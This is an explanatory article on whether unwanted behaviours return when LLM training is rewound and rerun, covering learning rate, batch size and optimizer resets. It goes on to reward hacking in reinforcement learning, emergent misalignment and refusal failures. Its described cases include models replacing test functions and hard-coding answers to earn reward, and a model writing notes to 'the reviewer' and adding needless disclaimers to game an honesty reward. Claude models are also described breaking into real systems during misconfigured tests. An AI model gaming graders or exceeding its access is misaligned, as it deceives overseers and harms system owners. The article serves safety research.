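In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) tested which effect is stronger. After training, they measured each model's loss on every training batch again, in the original order. A low loss indicates that the model has retained that batch well. In one model with 610 million weights, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The batches this model retained best came from before the drop, not from the end of training.

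They then trained ten versions of this model, inserting 5 billion tokens of code-rich text into a different tenth of the run each time. The version trained on this text during the best-retained stretch, before the drop, performed best on code-rich text. When the learning rate instead fell steadily to zero, retention peaked slightly before the end of the run.

The coefficients c(i) don't fully predict retention, because the network keeps changing and an old update gradually stops being useful for the batch that produced it. Bergsma and colleagues therefore predict the shape of the curve as 1 − c^p · s^m, where s is the fraction of training completed and p and m are fitted constants. The factor s^m further reduces the influence of early data.

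Another measure places the greatest influence nearer the middle of training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far each passage moved a model toward its final weights. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, the average movement peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Near the end, 8% to 10% of passages pushed the weights away from their final values. These estimates measure only distance, and a small late movement could still change whether a model refuses a request.

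Early data can have effects that later data don't remove. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) describes models with 100 million to 1 billion weights that trained on English either first or after text from a different distribution. The models that trained on the other text first ended with a substantially higher loss on English. Moving suspect text earlier in the run may therefore weaken its effect, but isn't equivalent to removing the text.

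Sorting the whole dataset seems to matter less in larger models. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) used Pythia models to compare random order with three orders based on linguistic features. Training went through the same sequence of phases under all four orders. Random order gave noisier gradients and more late instability in the smaller models, but the differences shrank as model size increased. Sorting also changed when each source appeared in training, so linguistic difficulty may not be the only cause of the differences.

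If a team resumes late in training, the remaining learning rate limits how much new data can change the model. If the rate has dropped to 1% of its peak, each update has about a hundredth of the effect of one made just before the drop. Replacing the remaining text would then shift the range of outcomes much less than replacing the same amount of text earlier.

### Learning rate

Changing a hyperparameter moves the resumed run away from the original, whether the change increases or reduces random variation between runs. It can still make reruns with the new setting more similar to one another, in which case one rerun is a better predictor of the next.

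Lowering the learning rate should slow the separation of branches, but small cuts had modest effects in Liu and colleagues' small model. When they repeated the run with the learning rate at 80% of its original value throughout, the update separation after 200 steps fell from 0.960 to 0.783 at the checkpoint that was most sensitive by their score. At the least sensitive checkpoint, it rose from 0.039 to 0.160.

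The damping they applied in the most sensitive periods came in three strengths. The largest cuts in the table follow from their formula and the highest sensitivity score:

| Version | Largest cut in learning rate | Other changes | Average update separation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AdamW | none | none | 0.514 | 3.919 |
| Basic | 29% | m slightly damped | 0.453 | 3.934 |
| Tuned | 13% | m damped, v slower, larger denominator, capped updates | 0.227 | 4.030 |
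| Strong | 21% | the same changes, but stronger | 0.137 | 4.143 |

The basic version made the deepest cut but reduced separation the least. Most of the tuned version's effect must therefore have come from its other changes, which directly limit how far a single step moves the weights. The strong version impaired learning the most, with a final loss 0.22 higher than ordinary AdamW's.

A lower learning rate can shift the range of outcomes for particular failures, even if it does little to make runs agree. If spikes occur because steps are too large for the curvature of the loss surface, a lower rate may make the steps small enough to be stable again. It also makes past updates influence the model for longer, roughly 1/(η · λ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay.

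### Warm-up after resuming

When Kwok and colleagues lengthened the warm-up of their image classifiers from 2% to 20% of training, disturbed copies ended with lower loss barriers between them. Also using a wider, shallower network lowered the barriers further but did not remove them when the copies were disturbed at the very start of training.

Those networks began with random weights. A team that resumes with a complete checkpoint has less need of a warm-up, because the optimizer's averages already match the weights. After a reset, a warm-up covers the period when the averages are unreliable. Suppose a weight's gradients have equal sizes and random signs. Just after the reset, the typical size of u is

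0.23 · √[(1 + 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9ⁿ)]

after n steps, with β₁ at 0.9. The first step is more than four times the usual size, the fifth about twice and the twentieth only 13% too large. Real gradients vary in size, so v needs longer to settle, roughly 20 steps with β₂ at 0.95 and 1,000 with β₂ at 0.999.

A warm-up slows learning while the learning rate is low. It also can't permanently prevent branches from diverging, since the differences between them will start to grow faster again once the rate has risen.

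### Batch size

A larger batch averages the gradient over more text. Using four times as many independent passages halves the random part of the gradient, so two shuffles produce more similar steps. Kwok and colleagues found that quadrupling the batch size also made their image classifiers more stable when they disturbed the weights once and trained the copies on identical batches. Sampling noise can't explain that result, because it didn't differ between the copies. The larger batches must have led the networks through regions where small differences grew less.

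With a fixed amount of data, a batch four times as large leaves a quarter as many updates. Developers often raise the learning rate to compensate, which may undo some of the added stability. The change also affects which data the model retains. Bergsma and colleagues express AdamW's memory as a fraction of the run,

τ = B / (η · λ · D)

where B is the batch size and D the total amount of data, both in tokens. If η and λ stay the same, quadrupling B quadruples τ, and the best-retained part of the data moves earlier. A team that changes the batch size at a resume point therefore also changes how much the text before that point counts.

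### Gradient clipping

Clipping scales a gradient down when its norm exceeds a limit. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient (m) and its square (v). With the common limit of 1, a gradient of norm 5 contributes a fifth as much to m and a twenty-fifth as much to v as it would unclipped. Because AdamW divides m by √v, scaling all gradients by the same constant would have little effect. Clipping therefore matters mainly when it shrinks some gradients more than others, which reduces the influence of unusual batches.

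Tighter gradient clipping probably does little to make ordinary reruns agree. SPAM, the spike-aware version of Adam, had the smallest gradients and the lowest validation loss of the three optimizers Liu and colleagues compared. Yet a small disturbance at a sensitive checkpoint changed 34.9% of the SPAM model's top predictions, nearly the same as the 35.7% for AdamW, so smaller gradients evidently don't ensure lower sensitivity. A tight clipping limit may still reduce the harm from a rare bad batch, but it also reduces what the model learns from text that is merely unusual or difficult.

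### Resetting the optimizer state

Setting the optimizer's m and v to zero makes branches identical again if they differ only in those values. If their weights differ even slightly, the reset may increase the difference, because tiny gradients of opposite sign then produce full-sized steps in opposite directions, as they do at the start of training.

Changing v is especially disruptive. When Liu and colleagues increased their random disturbance of v from a millionth of its overall size to a ten-thousandth, the distance between the weights rose from 0.113 to 0.818. The same increase made little difference when they disturbed the weights or m. One likely reason is that v varies enormously from weight to weight, so a change that is small compared with v as a whole can be huge for a weight whose own v is close to zero. That weight then takes a much larger or smaller step. A full reset is a far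 bigger change, so it should thoroughly re-randomize the outcome.

SPAM also resets its averages during training. At the checkpoints that were least sensitive by Liu and colleagues' score, its branches separated by 0.594, compared with 0.040 for AdamW. The optimizers differ in other ways, so the resets may not be the cause, but this result is no reason to expect resets to make reruns more repeatable. A reset need not reduce what the model learns in the end if a suitable warm-up follows it.

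## Reinforcement learning: when the replayed run writes its own data

In pretraining, the text exists before the run begins, so a resumed run can train on the same passages again. In reinforcement learning, developers supply only the prompts, such as coding problems, and the model writes several attempts at each one, called rollouts. A grader, such as a set of tests or another model, scores the rollouts. The training step then makes high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, so the model learns from text it has just written.

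In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so "the same data" is ambiguous when a team goes back to a checkpoint. The team can train on the rollouts that the original run saved, or it can reuse only the prompts and have the model generate new rollouts. If the original model learned to cheat, the saved rollouts contain the cheating, but new ones might not.

### Logged and fresh rollouts

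Training on logged rollouts is much like repeating a stretch of pretraining, but the log must contain more than the text. Many systems generate rollouts with slightly outdated weights. They correct for this by comparing each token's probability under the current weights with its probability when it was generated, so the log must include the old probabilities. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a setup in which the rollouts were one step old and the software skipped updates for some groups of rollouts. To replay such a run, a team would also need to know which weights generated each rollout and which groups the software skipped.

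Generating the same rollouts again requires more:

| | To train on logged rollouts | To generate the same rollouts again |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler | The tokens and their old probabilities | The random state for every rollout, the temperature and the length limits |
| Environment | Only the text it returned | Software versions, files, time limits and replies from outside services |
| Grader | The scores | The exact tests, or the grading model with its prompt and random state |
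| Batching | Which rollouts went into each update | The same, plus which requests the generator processed together |
| Weights | Which version wrote each rollout | The exact weights at every step |

Some of these items are hard to control. A program that takes 9.9 seconds to run one day and 10.1 the next will exceed a ten-second limit only on the second day. Batching matters because the number of requests processed together can change the order in which the model adds numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded.

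In reinforcement learning, rounding can also change the training data, which it doesn't do in pretraining. The sampler picks each token by drawing a random number and comparing it with the model's probabilities. With the same random numbers, a tiny difference in the probabilities usually leads to the same token. But if a step has 256 rollouts of 500 tokens each, and rounding changes one choice in 10,000, about 13 tokens change at every step. After each changed token, the rest of the rollout may be completely different, and the next update trains on that text.

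Logged rollouts are useful for diagnosis. A team can find the first attempt that earned a reward by cheating, delete it from the log and check whether the following steps still make cheating more common. The logs are less useful after a change to the training recipe, because a model trained differently would have written different attempts. Small differences in token probabilities compound over a long rollout. If the new weights make every token 0.1% more likely than the old ones did, a rollout of 1,500 tokens becomes about 4.5 times as likely. A team that wants to continue the run therefore has to let the model write fresh rollouts eventually.

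### The chance of finding a rare cheat

With fresh rollouts, a cheat can return only if the model happens to try it again. Suppose the model at the checkpoint cheats in 1 of every 100,000 rollouts, and each step uses 256 rollouts. Until the model finds the cheat, training can't reinforce it, so the probability stays roughly constant. The chance of at least one find in 200 steps is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^(256 × 200) ≈ 40%

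With twice as many rollouts per step, the chance rises to about 64%. It depends even more on how often the model cheats at the checkpoint:

| Cheating rate at the checkpoint | Found within 200 steps, 256 rollouts per step | Found within 200 steps, 512 rollouts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.4% | more than 99.9% |

If the cheating rate is 1 in 100,000, a run resumed without any fix has a 60% chance of completing the next 200 steps without a cheat. That chance falls to 5% over about 1,170 steps.

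EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has explored whether a comparison of this kind could show that a run is safe. If the cheating rate is low enough relative to the number of rollouts in the run, the run is very unlikely to produce a model that cheats. But such a low rate is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, ordinary sampling would take about 300,000 rollouts without a cheat, almost six times the 51,200 in the 200 steps themselves. EleutherAI tried to reduce this number with importance sampling, which generates more of the rare cases and corrects for it afterwards. But so many different texts count as cheating that the method can easily miss some.

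### How reward amplifies the first find

Once the model has found a cheat that works, the training step reinforces it strongly. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes a rollout more likely, and a larger one has a stronger effect. Take the rewards that Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, used for coding problems. A program earns 0.5 if it compiles and 3 more if it passes the tests, honestly or not. If all n programs in a group compile and k of them pass, each passing program has an advantage of √((n − k)/k). For groups of 16:

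| Programs that pass | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 1.00 |
| 13 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0 |

A cheat that is the only program to pass a hard problem therefore gets about eight times as much reinforcement as one that passes alongside 12 correct solutions. If every other program also passes, the cheat gets no reinforcement.

One update may change the model's behavior only slightly on any single prompt, but each time the model finds the cheat, it becomes more likely to find it again. Suppose each find makes the cheat ten times as common across all prompts (an invented figure). Starting from 1 in 100,000, the average wait would be 391 steps for the first find, 40 for the second and 4 for the third. Nearly all the variation in when cheating takes over would come from the wait for the first find.

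A model that discovers an exploit on one problem may also fail to use it on others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a dataset of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to cheat on it very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. The researchers suspect that when a Qwen 3 model learns to cheat on one problem, it tends not to generalise the cheating to others. GPT-OSS models generalised much more readily in fine-tuning experiments. An exploitable reward therefore doesn't guarantee that cheating will become dominant before a run ends.

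### Does the feedback make runs diverge?

Some alignment researchers expect this feedback to be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety. Two pretraining runs that have drifted apart still train on the same text, which keeps pulling their predictions together. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so once it begins to cheat or to solve the problems, it produces more examples of that behavior to learn from. A small early difference could determine which behavior becomes more common.

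In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report experiments that partly support this. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on coding problems where it could replace the test function with its own. They repeated each run ten times, using a different seed each time, which also changed the order of the problems. They counted a run as cheating if cheats came to outnumber correct solutions.

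All ten runs cheated when trained on a hard set of problems, of which the model could solve 20% before training. Six of ten cheated on an easier set, of which it could solve 49%. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so the comparison is only moderate evidence that the easier set lowers the risk. The timing is stronger evidence, because cheating began about 70 steps later on average with the easier problems. The advantages in the table above suggest that this happens because more solutions to an easier problem are correct, so each successful cheat receives a smaller advantage.

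On the easier set, the same recipe led to cheating in some runs and not in others, as expected from the argument. The difference between runs also seems to have lasted, since cheating rates changed only slightly when Wong and colleagues extended these runs from 400 to 800 steps.

The hard set shows the opposite effect. All ten runs reached the same result, which puts the probability of recurrence from the start of training at 74% or more. When a cheat is easy to find and earns more reward than honest work, the feedback leads different runs to the same behaviour, and chance mainly affects how soon they reach it.

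It is also unclear whether feedback is the main source of path dependence. Pretraining has no such loop, yet the models from Chang and colleagues' repeated pretraining runs differed considerably in how well they resisted jailbreaks. A direct test would start two sets of branches from one checkpoint, train one set on logged rollouts and the other on fresh ones, and compare how much the branches vary within each set. Wong and colleagues' runs don't isolate the effect of feedback because the problem order changed too. The feedback argument is most convincing for behaviours that are rare at first and earn high rewards.

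### How much the onset varies between repeated runs

Deng and colleagues studied when cheating occurred in 325 runs that used 33 recipes. The runs produced over 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. The models were Qwen3-4B and a version with 0.6 billion weights.

In 305 of the runs, the prompt mentioned that a run_tests() function would check the model's program but did not include its code. The model could write its own version, and passing that version earned full reward. Deng and colleagues counted even a correct program as a cheat if the model had added a test function weaker than the real tests. In the other 20 runs, the prompt included a few example tests, and the model could earn full reward by hard-coding their answers. They counted hard-coding as a cheat only if the program passed every example and none of the hidden tests.

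Deng and colleagues define the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheat. By this definition, a run in which 30% of rollouts cheat and 20% are correct hasn't reached onset, but it counts as cheating by Wong and colleagues' definition. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a third definition, for written answers that a grader scores against a list of criteria. It requires both a gap between the training score and a cleaner score, and enough high-scoring answers that use the shortcut. In that study, exploits based on tone or word choice tended to appear early, and answers that praised themselves appeared later. Because these definitions can give different results, a team needs to use the same one before and after a rewind.

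For eight recipes, Deng and colleagues trained the larger model ten times. A recipe includes the order of the prompts, so the repeated runs used the same prompts in the same order but generated new rollouts. This closely resembles resuming with fresh rollouts, except that each run began at the first step. They repeatedly split the ten runs at random into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group to predict that of the other. They then compared these errors with those of their simulator, also called SimHack:

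| Recipe | Error when predicting from five real runs | Error of the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts most prone to cheating last | 45% | 18% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 40% | 19% |
| Random order, second shuffle | 28% | 14% |
| Prompts most prone to cheating first | 27% | 8% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 22% | 8% |
| Random order, first shuffle | 17% | 13% |
| Easiest prompts first | 9% | 10% |
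| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 23.5% | 11.3% |

The first column of errors shows how unpredictable the onset is even when the recipe stays the same. The medians of two sets of five runs differed by almost a quarter on average, and single runs normally differ by more. If a team resumes once and cheating becomes dominant 30% later than before, chance alone could easily explain the delay.

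The zeros for the lower learning rate probably arose because none of those ten runs reached onset, not because the timing was unusually precise. For any run that never reached onset, Deng and colleagues recorded the last step instead. Without this recipe, the average errors are 27% for the real runs and 13% for the simulator.

### Simulating the onset

The simulator does not model the network's weights. For each training prompt, it keeps the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a cheat or something else. At each simulated step, it takes the prompts that the recipe specifies, draws random rollouts from these probabilities and updates them for every prompt. The update works on log-odds, the logarithm of how likely one outcome is compared with another. In simplified notation,

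g(t) = A(t) · s(t) + b(t)

M(t+1) = β · M(t) + (1 − β) · g(t)

s(t+1) = s(t) + ρ(t) · M(t+1)

Here, s is how far training has shifted the log-odds of an outcome on one prompt, starting from zero. A amplifies or weakens the existing shift, and b adds a new one. M is a running average like the m in AdamW, and ρ follows the learning-rate schedule.

The values of a and b depend on the rollouts the simulator has just drawn, weighted by their advantages, so a successful cheat on one prompt can raise the probability of cheating on others. Learning a separate effect for every pair of prompts would take about a million numbers for 992 problems. The simulator instead gives each prompt and outcome two short lists of numbers, one for the influence it has and one for the influence it receives. To get the effect of one prompt on another, it multiplies the first prompt's list for influence it has by the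 second prompt's list for influence it receives.

Deng and colleagues fitted all these quantities to ten runs of the smaller model and then simulated 100 runs for each of the larger model's recipes. They needed no reinforcement learning on the larger model, only rollouts from before training to set the starting probabilities. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model at 49 hours each.

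The simulated medians were closer to the held-out runs than the medians of five real runs were. Some advantage is expected, because 100 simulated runs average out much of the chance that affects five real ones. The simulator also ranked the eight recipes more accurately, with a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual order, compared with 0.67 for the real runs. It had little advantage in predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, with an error score of 0.079 compared with 0.083 for the real runs.

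The method works only for cheats that a team can already detect. In the run_tests() environment, Deng and colleagues estimated the starting probabilities from 1,024 rollouts per prompt, too few to usually reveal a cheat that occurs once in 100,000 attempts on that prompt. The simulator replaces a probability of zero with a small positive number, so its forecast for a cheat that nobody has observed on any prompt would depend heavily on that number.

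### What changes the onset

A higher cheating rate before training did not always mean an earlier onset. One reason may be that prompts differ in how much cheating on them spreads to other prompts. In the runs with visible examples, programs that passed the examples by hard-coding were at first rarer than ordinary wrong programs that passed them, but hard-coding eventually took over. Deng and colleagues used the simulator's b terms to rank prompts by how strongly a cheat on one raises cheating on others. The sample rollouts for the three highest-ranked prompts were shortcuts or hard-coded answers, such as a program that returned stored results for three specific inputs and zero for everything else.

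More rollouts per prompt can make cheating start earlier. Deng and colleagues attribute this to a greater chance of discovering a rare cheat, as in the calculation above. Larger groups also increase the advantage of a lone success, from 3.87 in a group of 16 to 7.94 in a group of 64. But Deng and colleagues measure the onset in steps, so part of the effect comes from each step including more attempts.

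The order of the prompts mattered too, and putting the easiest problems first led to an earlier onset than many other orders. This is compatible with Wong and colleagues' result, because they replaced hard problems with easier ones, whereas Deng and colleagues only changed when each problem appeared. An easy-first order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where few correct solutions compete with a cheat.

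Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four promising orders of their own design and tested them in real training. On average, the onset came 96.6% later than with four standard orders: random, easiest first, most prone to cheating first, and least prone to cheating first. The proportion of honest correct solutions, measured before the onset, was 4.7% higher in relative terms, but runs with a later onset also had more time to learn before that measurement.

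All of these orders used the same problems and the same exploitable reward, so a later onset doesn't mean the incentive to cheat has gone. If a team resumes with a new order and finishes before cheating becomes widespread, the delay may be enough for that run. But if the team later extends training or reuses the environment, the model can still discover that cheating earns reward.

The choice of checkpoint also matters, because the onset, as Deng and colleagues define it, comes long after a cheat has begun to spread. On the log-odds scale, a cheating rate that starts at 1 in 100,000 is 40% of the way to half of all rollouts when it reaches 1 in 1,000, and 60% of the way when it reaches 1%. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, with 256 rollouts per step, 77% of steps would contain no cheats. A team that goes back just far enough for its logs to look clean may therefore resume from a model that will cheat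 again within a few steps.

### When laboratories have gone back

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on its Claude Mythos Preview model in February 2026. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits and changed the training environments to keep it from learning them again.

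No branch resumed in the old environments, so we can't tell how much each measure contributed. But the disclaimers would probably have returned after a rewind alone. Assistants often add caveats, so the model would soon have written some again, and the same reward would have reinforced them.

Correcting rewards was a much larger task than undoing three days of training. By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April, it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During that time, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its training mix for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and put them back only after fixing them. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

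Early detection limits how much training a team has to discard. Anthropic did not notice Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since introduced tools designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and to pause automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. A pause stops further reinforcement but leaves the weights as they are, so the team still has to decide whether to return to an earlier checkpoint.

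Saved rollouts can help with that decision. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during misconfigured security tests, Anthropic looked for the source of one of the faults involved, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task. The company found examples in its reinforcement learning transcripts, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. Rewinding part of the reinforcement learning would probably not have removed this tendency, because earlier checkpoints seem to have had it to about the same degree.

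## Whether an unwanted disposition returns in a rerun

A rerun can end with almost the same loss as the original run but very different weights, and neither fact shows whether an unwanted disposition has returned. Only a few experiments have compared the behaviour of several models trained in the same way.

### A hundred branches from one checkpoint

In an early experiment of this kind, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned the same BERT checkpoint 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random initial weights of a small output layer.

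On an ordinary test, every branch scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two branches gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. McCoy and colleagues then tried questions designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will answer that it does. The branches' accuracy on questions of this type ranged from 0% to 66%.

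McCoy and colleagues think that many solutions fit the training data about equally well, so the one a branch finds depends on chance. The later paper *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) supports this, reporting that branches that relied on word matching and those that used grammar ended in separate regions of low loss.

Chance mattered much less for other questions, and the branches scored fairly consistently on five of the test's six main types. A rerun can therefore be much more likely to bring back one of a model's habits than another.

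### Which harmful requests a model fails to refuse

Chang and colleagues' 150 models provide a similar test for refusals, and they include repeats of pretraining as well as fine-tuning. The researchers collected 20 answers from every model to each harmful prompt and used another model to judge which answers were refusals. This gave each model a list of 3,212 failure rates, one per prompt. They then correlated the lists between pairs of models. A high correlation means that the two models fail on mostly the same prompts, even if one fails more often overall.

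Twenty answers give only a rough estimate. If a model fails to refuse a prompt half the time, the measured rate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. These errors lower the correlation, so even two identical models would fall short of 1. Chang and colleagues therefore used a correction that dates from 1904. It starts with each model's reliability ρ, which estimates how well its measured rates would match those from 20 new answers:

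ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

Here h is the correlation between the rates from the odd-numbered answers and the rates from the even-numbered ones. Each half contains only ten answers, so h understates the reliability of all 20, and the formula adjusts for this. For two models a and b,

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(ρ(a) · ρ(b))

Suppose h is 0.90 for both models, which makes their reliability about 0.947. The correction then raises a measured correlation of 0.80 to 0.845. Two identical models would have a measured correlation of about 0.947, which the correction raises to 1.

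| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The base model, with post-training data in a different order | 0.984 |
| The corpus and the pretraining seed, but not the run itself | 0.844 |
| Only the corpus | 0.811 |
| Neither the corpus nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

The figure for repeated seeds comes from a single corpus, and the others are averages over the set of 25. Switching to another base model pretrained on the same corpus lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the corpus as well lowers it by only another 0.032. Which prompts a model fails on therefore depends mostly on the particular pretraining run.

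The slight benefit of repeating the seed does not extend to other kinds of prompt. On plainly worded harmful requests, reruns with the same seed correlated at 0.899, compared with 0.890 for runs with different seeds. On harmless prompts, where refusing is a mistake, same-seed reruns correlated less than runs with different seeds, at 0.819 compared with 0.851.

Even at a correlation of 0.811, the models' failures overlap a lot. When one model failed to refuse a prompt at least nine times in ten, a second model from the same base also failed that often in 75.0% of cases, compared with 60.9% for a model from another run on the same corpus and 58.7% for one from a different corpus. By this strict definition, a particular failure has about a 75% chance of recurring if a team repeats only the post-training, and about a 61% chance if it also repeats the pretraining with a new seed.

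Some of the overlap exists because almost any of these models finds certain requests hard to refuse. For 1,212 of the prompts, Chang and colleagues could estimate how much the request and the style of wording each contributed to a model's failure rate. When they subtracted both effects and compared what was left, the gap between models with the same base and models with only the same corpus grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The failures that the request and the wording alone don't explain are thus much more specific to a model's pretraining run.

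A model's failure rates are specific enough to identify its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of 75 pretraining runs and tried to match it to another model from the same run by comparing failure rates. They found the right match every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 random prompts. Identifying the corpus of a model from an unfamiliar run was much harder, and the best match was correct for 24 of 50 models.

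The judge missed many refusals, so it put the average failure rate at 52.8%, which an audit lowered to 27.8%. This error matters less for the comparison between models, because human labels on a sample of answers gave a similar gap (0.156, compared with the judge's 0.203). The gap also reappeared with different safety data in post-training and in models with 150 million and 300 million weights.

Nobody knows whether the effect is as large in models with well over a billion weights. Repeating pretraining gets expensive as models grow. Chang and colleagues cite ten pretraining runs of 7-billion-weight models that each took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

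### How often a model fails

The corpus hardly affects which prompts a model fails on, but it accounted for 49% of the variance in how often these models failed, more than any other factor. Both results can hold because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall failure rate. If one corpus made a model fail ten percentage points more often on every prompt, the correlation would not change.

Whether the failure returns depends on how the team defines it. If the failure is that the model answers one particular request, a new pretraining run has a fair chance of removing it. If the model answers a broad set of requests at a high rate, a new run on the same corpus is more likely to reproduce the failure, though with different requests among those it answers most often.

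A team that tests a rerun only on prompts on which the original model failed will probably see an improvement even if the overall failure rate has not changed. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts on which each model failed most often and gave them to other models. Models from another run on the same corpus failed about 7% less often on these prompts, although neither run was better on average.

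Even when one model is tested on the full set of prompts, the estimated average failure rate for its corpus has a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the typical difference between corpora. Using three base models reduces the standard error to 1.99 points.

The same distinction between rate and pattern applies to other kinds of bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can be misaligned in entirely different ways. A rerun could therefore match the original run's benchmark score and still be misaligned in a different way.

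### Emergent misalignment across models and seeds

Developers deliberately train models to refuse, but other dispositions appear as side effects of training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow task.

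Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how reliably fine-tuning on insecure code produces an unwanted disposition. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights on insecure code for about 40 steps, usually with two seeds each, and fine-tuned the same models on secure code for comparison. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what they would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 fine-tuned on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version fine-tuned on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

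Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a run as misaligned if its average score was significantly lower than that of the matching secure-code run. Five models met this definition with at least one seed:

| Model | Weights | Drop in score, first seed | Drop in score, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
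| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds. The 11 models with two seeds give a rough estimate of how often misalignment recurs when fine-tuning is repeated with a new seed. Seven of their runs were misaligned, and for four of those seven (57%), the same model's other run was misaligned too. For the 15 runs that were not misaligned, the other run was misaligned in three cases (20%). Misalignment was therefore more likely, though far from certain, when the model's other seed had also produced it.

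The yes-or-no count also exaggerates some of the disagreements. Llama-3.1-70B's first seed missed the 0.05 significance threshold with a p-value of 0.051. In all three models with a split result, both seeds moved in the same direction but by different amounts.

Changing the training data made more difference than changing the seed. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned by the same test. The test includes questions about harm and safety, so the medical advice is closer than the code to what the test measures.

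Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported a similar pattern in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including law, car repair and mathematics, with three seeds for each dataset. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of good advice did not. Rerunning the training on such data with a different seed would therefore be unlikely to prevent the misalignment.

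Larger models were more susceptible. With insecure code, only models above 200 billion weights became misaligned with both seeds, and with medical advice the correlation between size and the drop in score was 0.90. Experiments on small models may therefore underestimate how often this disposition returns in a large one. But the largest models came from only a few families, so size may not be the cause.

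### How early the misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints every few steps and looked for the last one that was not significantly misaligned. They measured how much of the intended skill, writing insecure code, the model had already learned by then:

| Model | Seed | Last clean checkpoint | Share of task skill learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | Step 8 | 93% |
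| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Second | Step 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | First | Step 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | Second | Step 12 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Second | Step 36 | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Second | Step 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Second | Step 32 | 100% |

On average, the last clean checkpoint kept 93% of the task skill. In these runs, most of the misalignment came from training that added little of that skill, so a team could return to that checkpoint and stop there. If it resumed with the same data and trained to the end, the misalignment would probably return, at least in the two models that developed it with both seeds. The timing would be harder to predict, since Qwen3-235B was still clean at step 24 with one seed but only until step 12 with the other. The onset of reward hacking also varied between repeated runs.

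Early stopping did not work for the medical advice. One model had no clean checkpoint at all, and none of the others had one after step 4. At the last clean checkpoint, the loss had fallen by an average of only 39% of its eventual drop. The models learned the task and the misalignment together, so no earlier checkpoint had most of the task learning without the misalignment.

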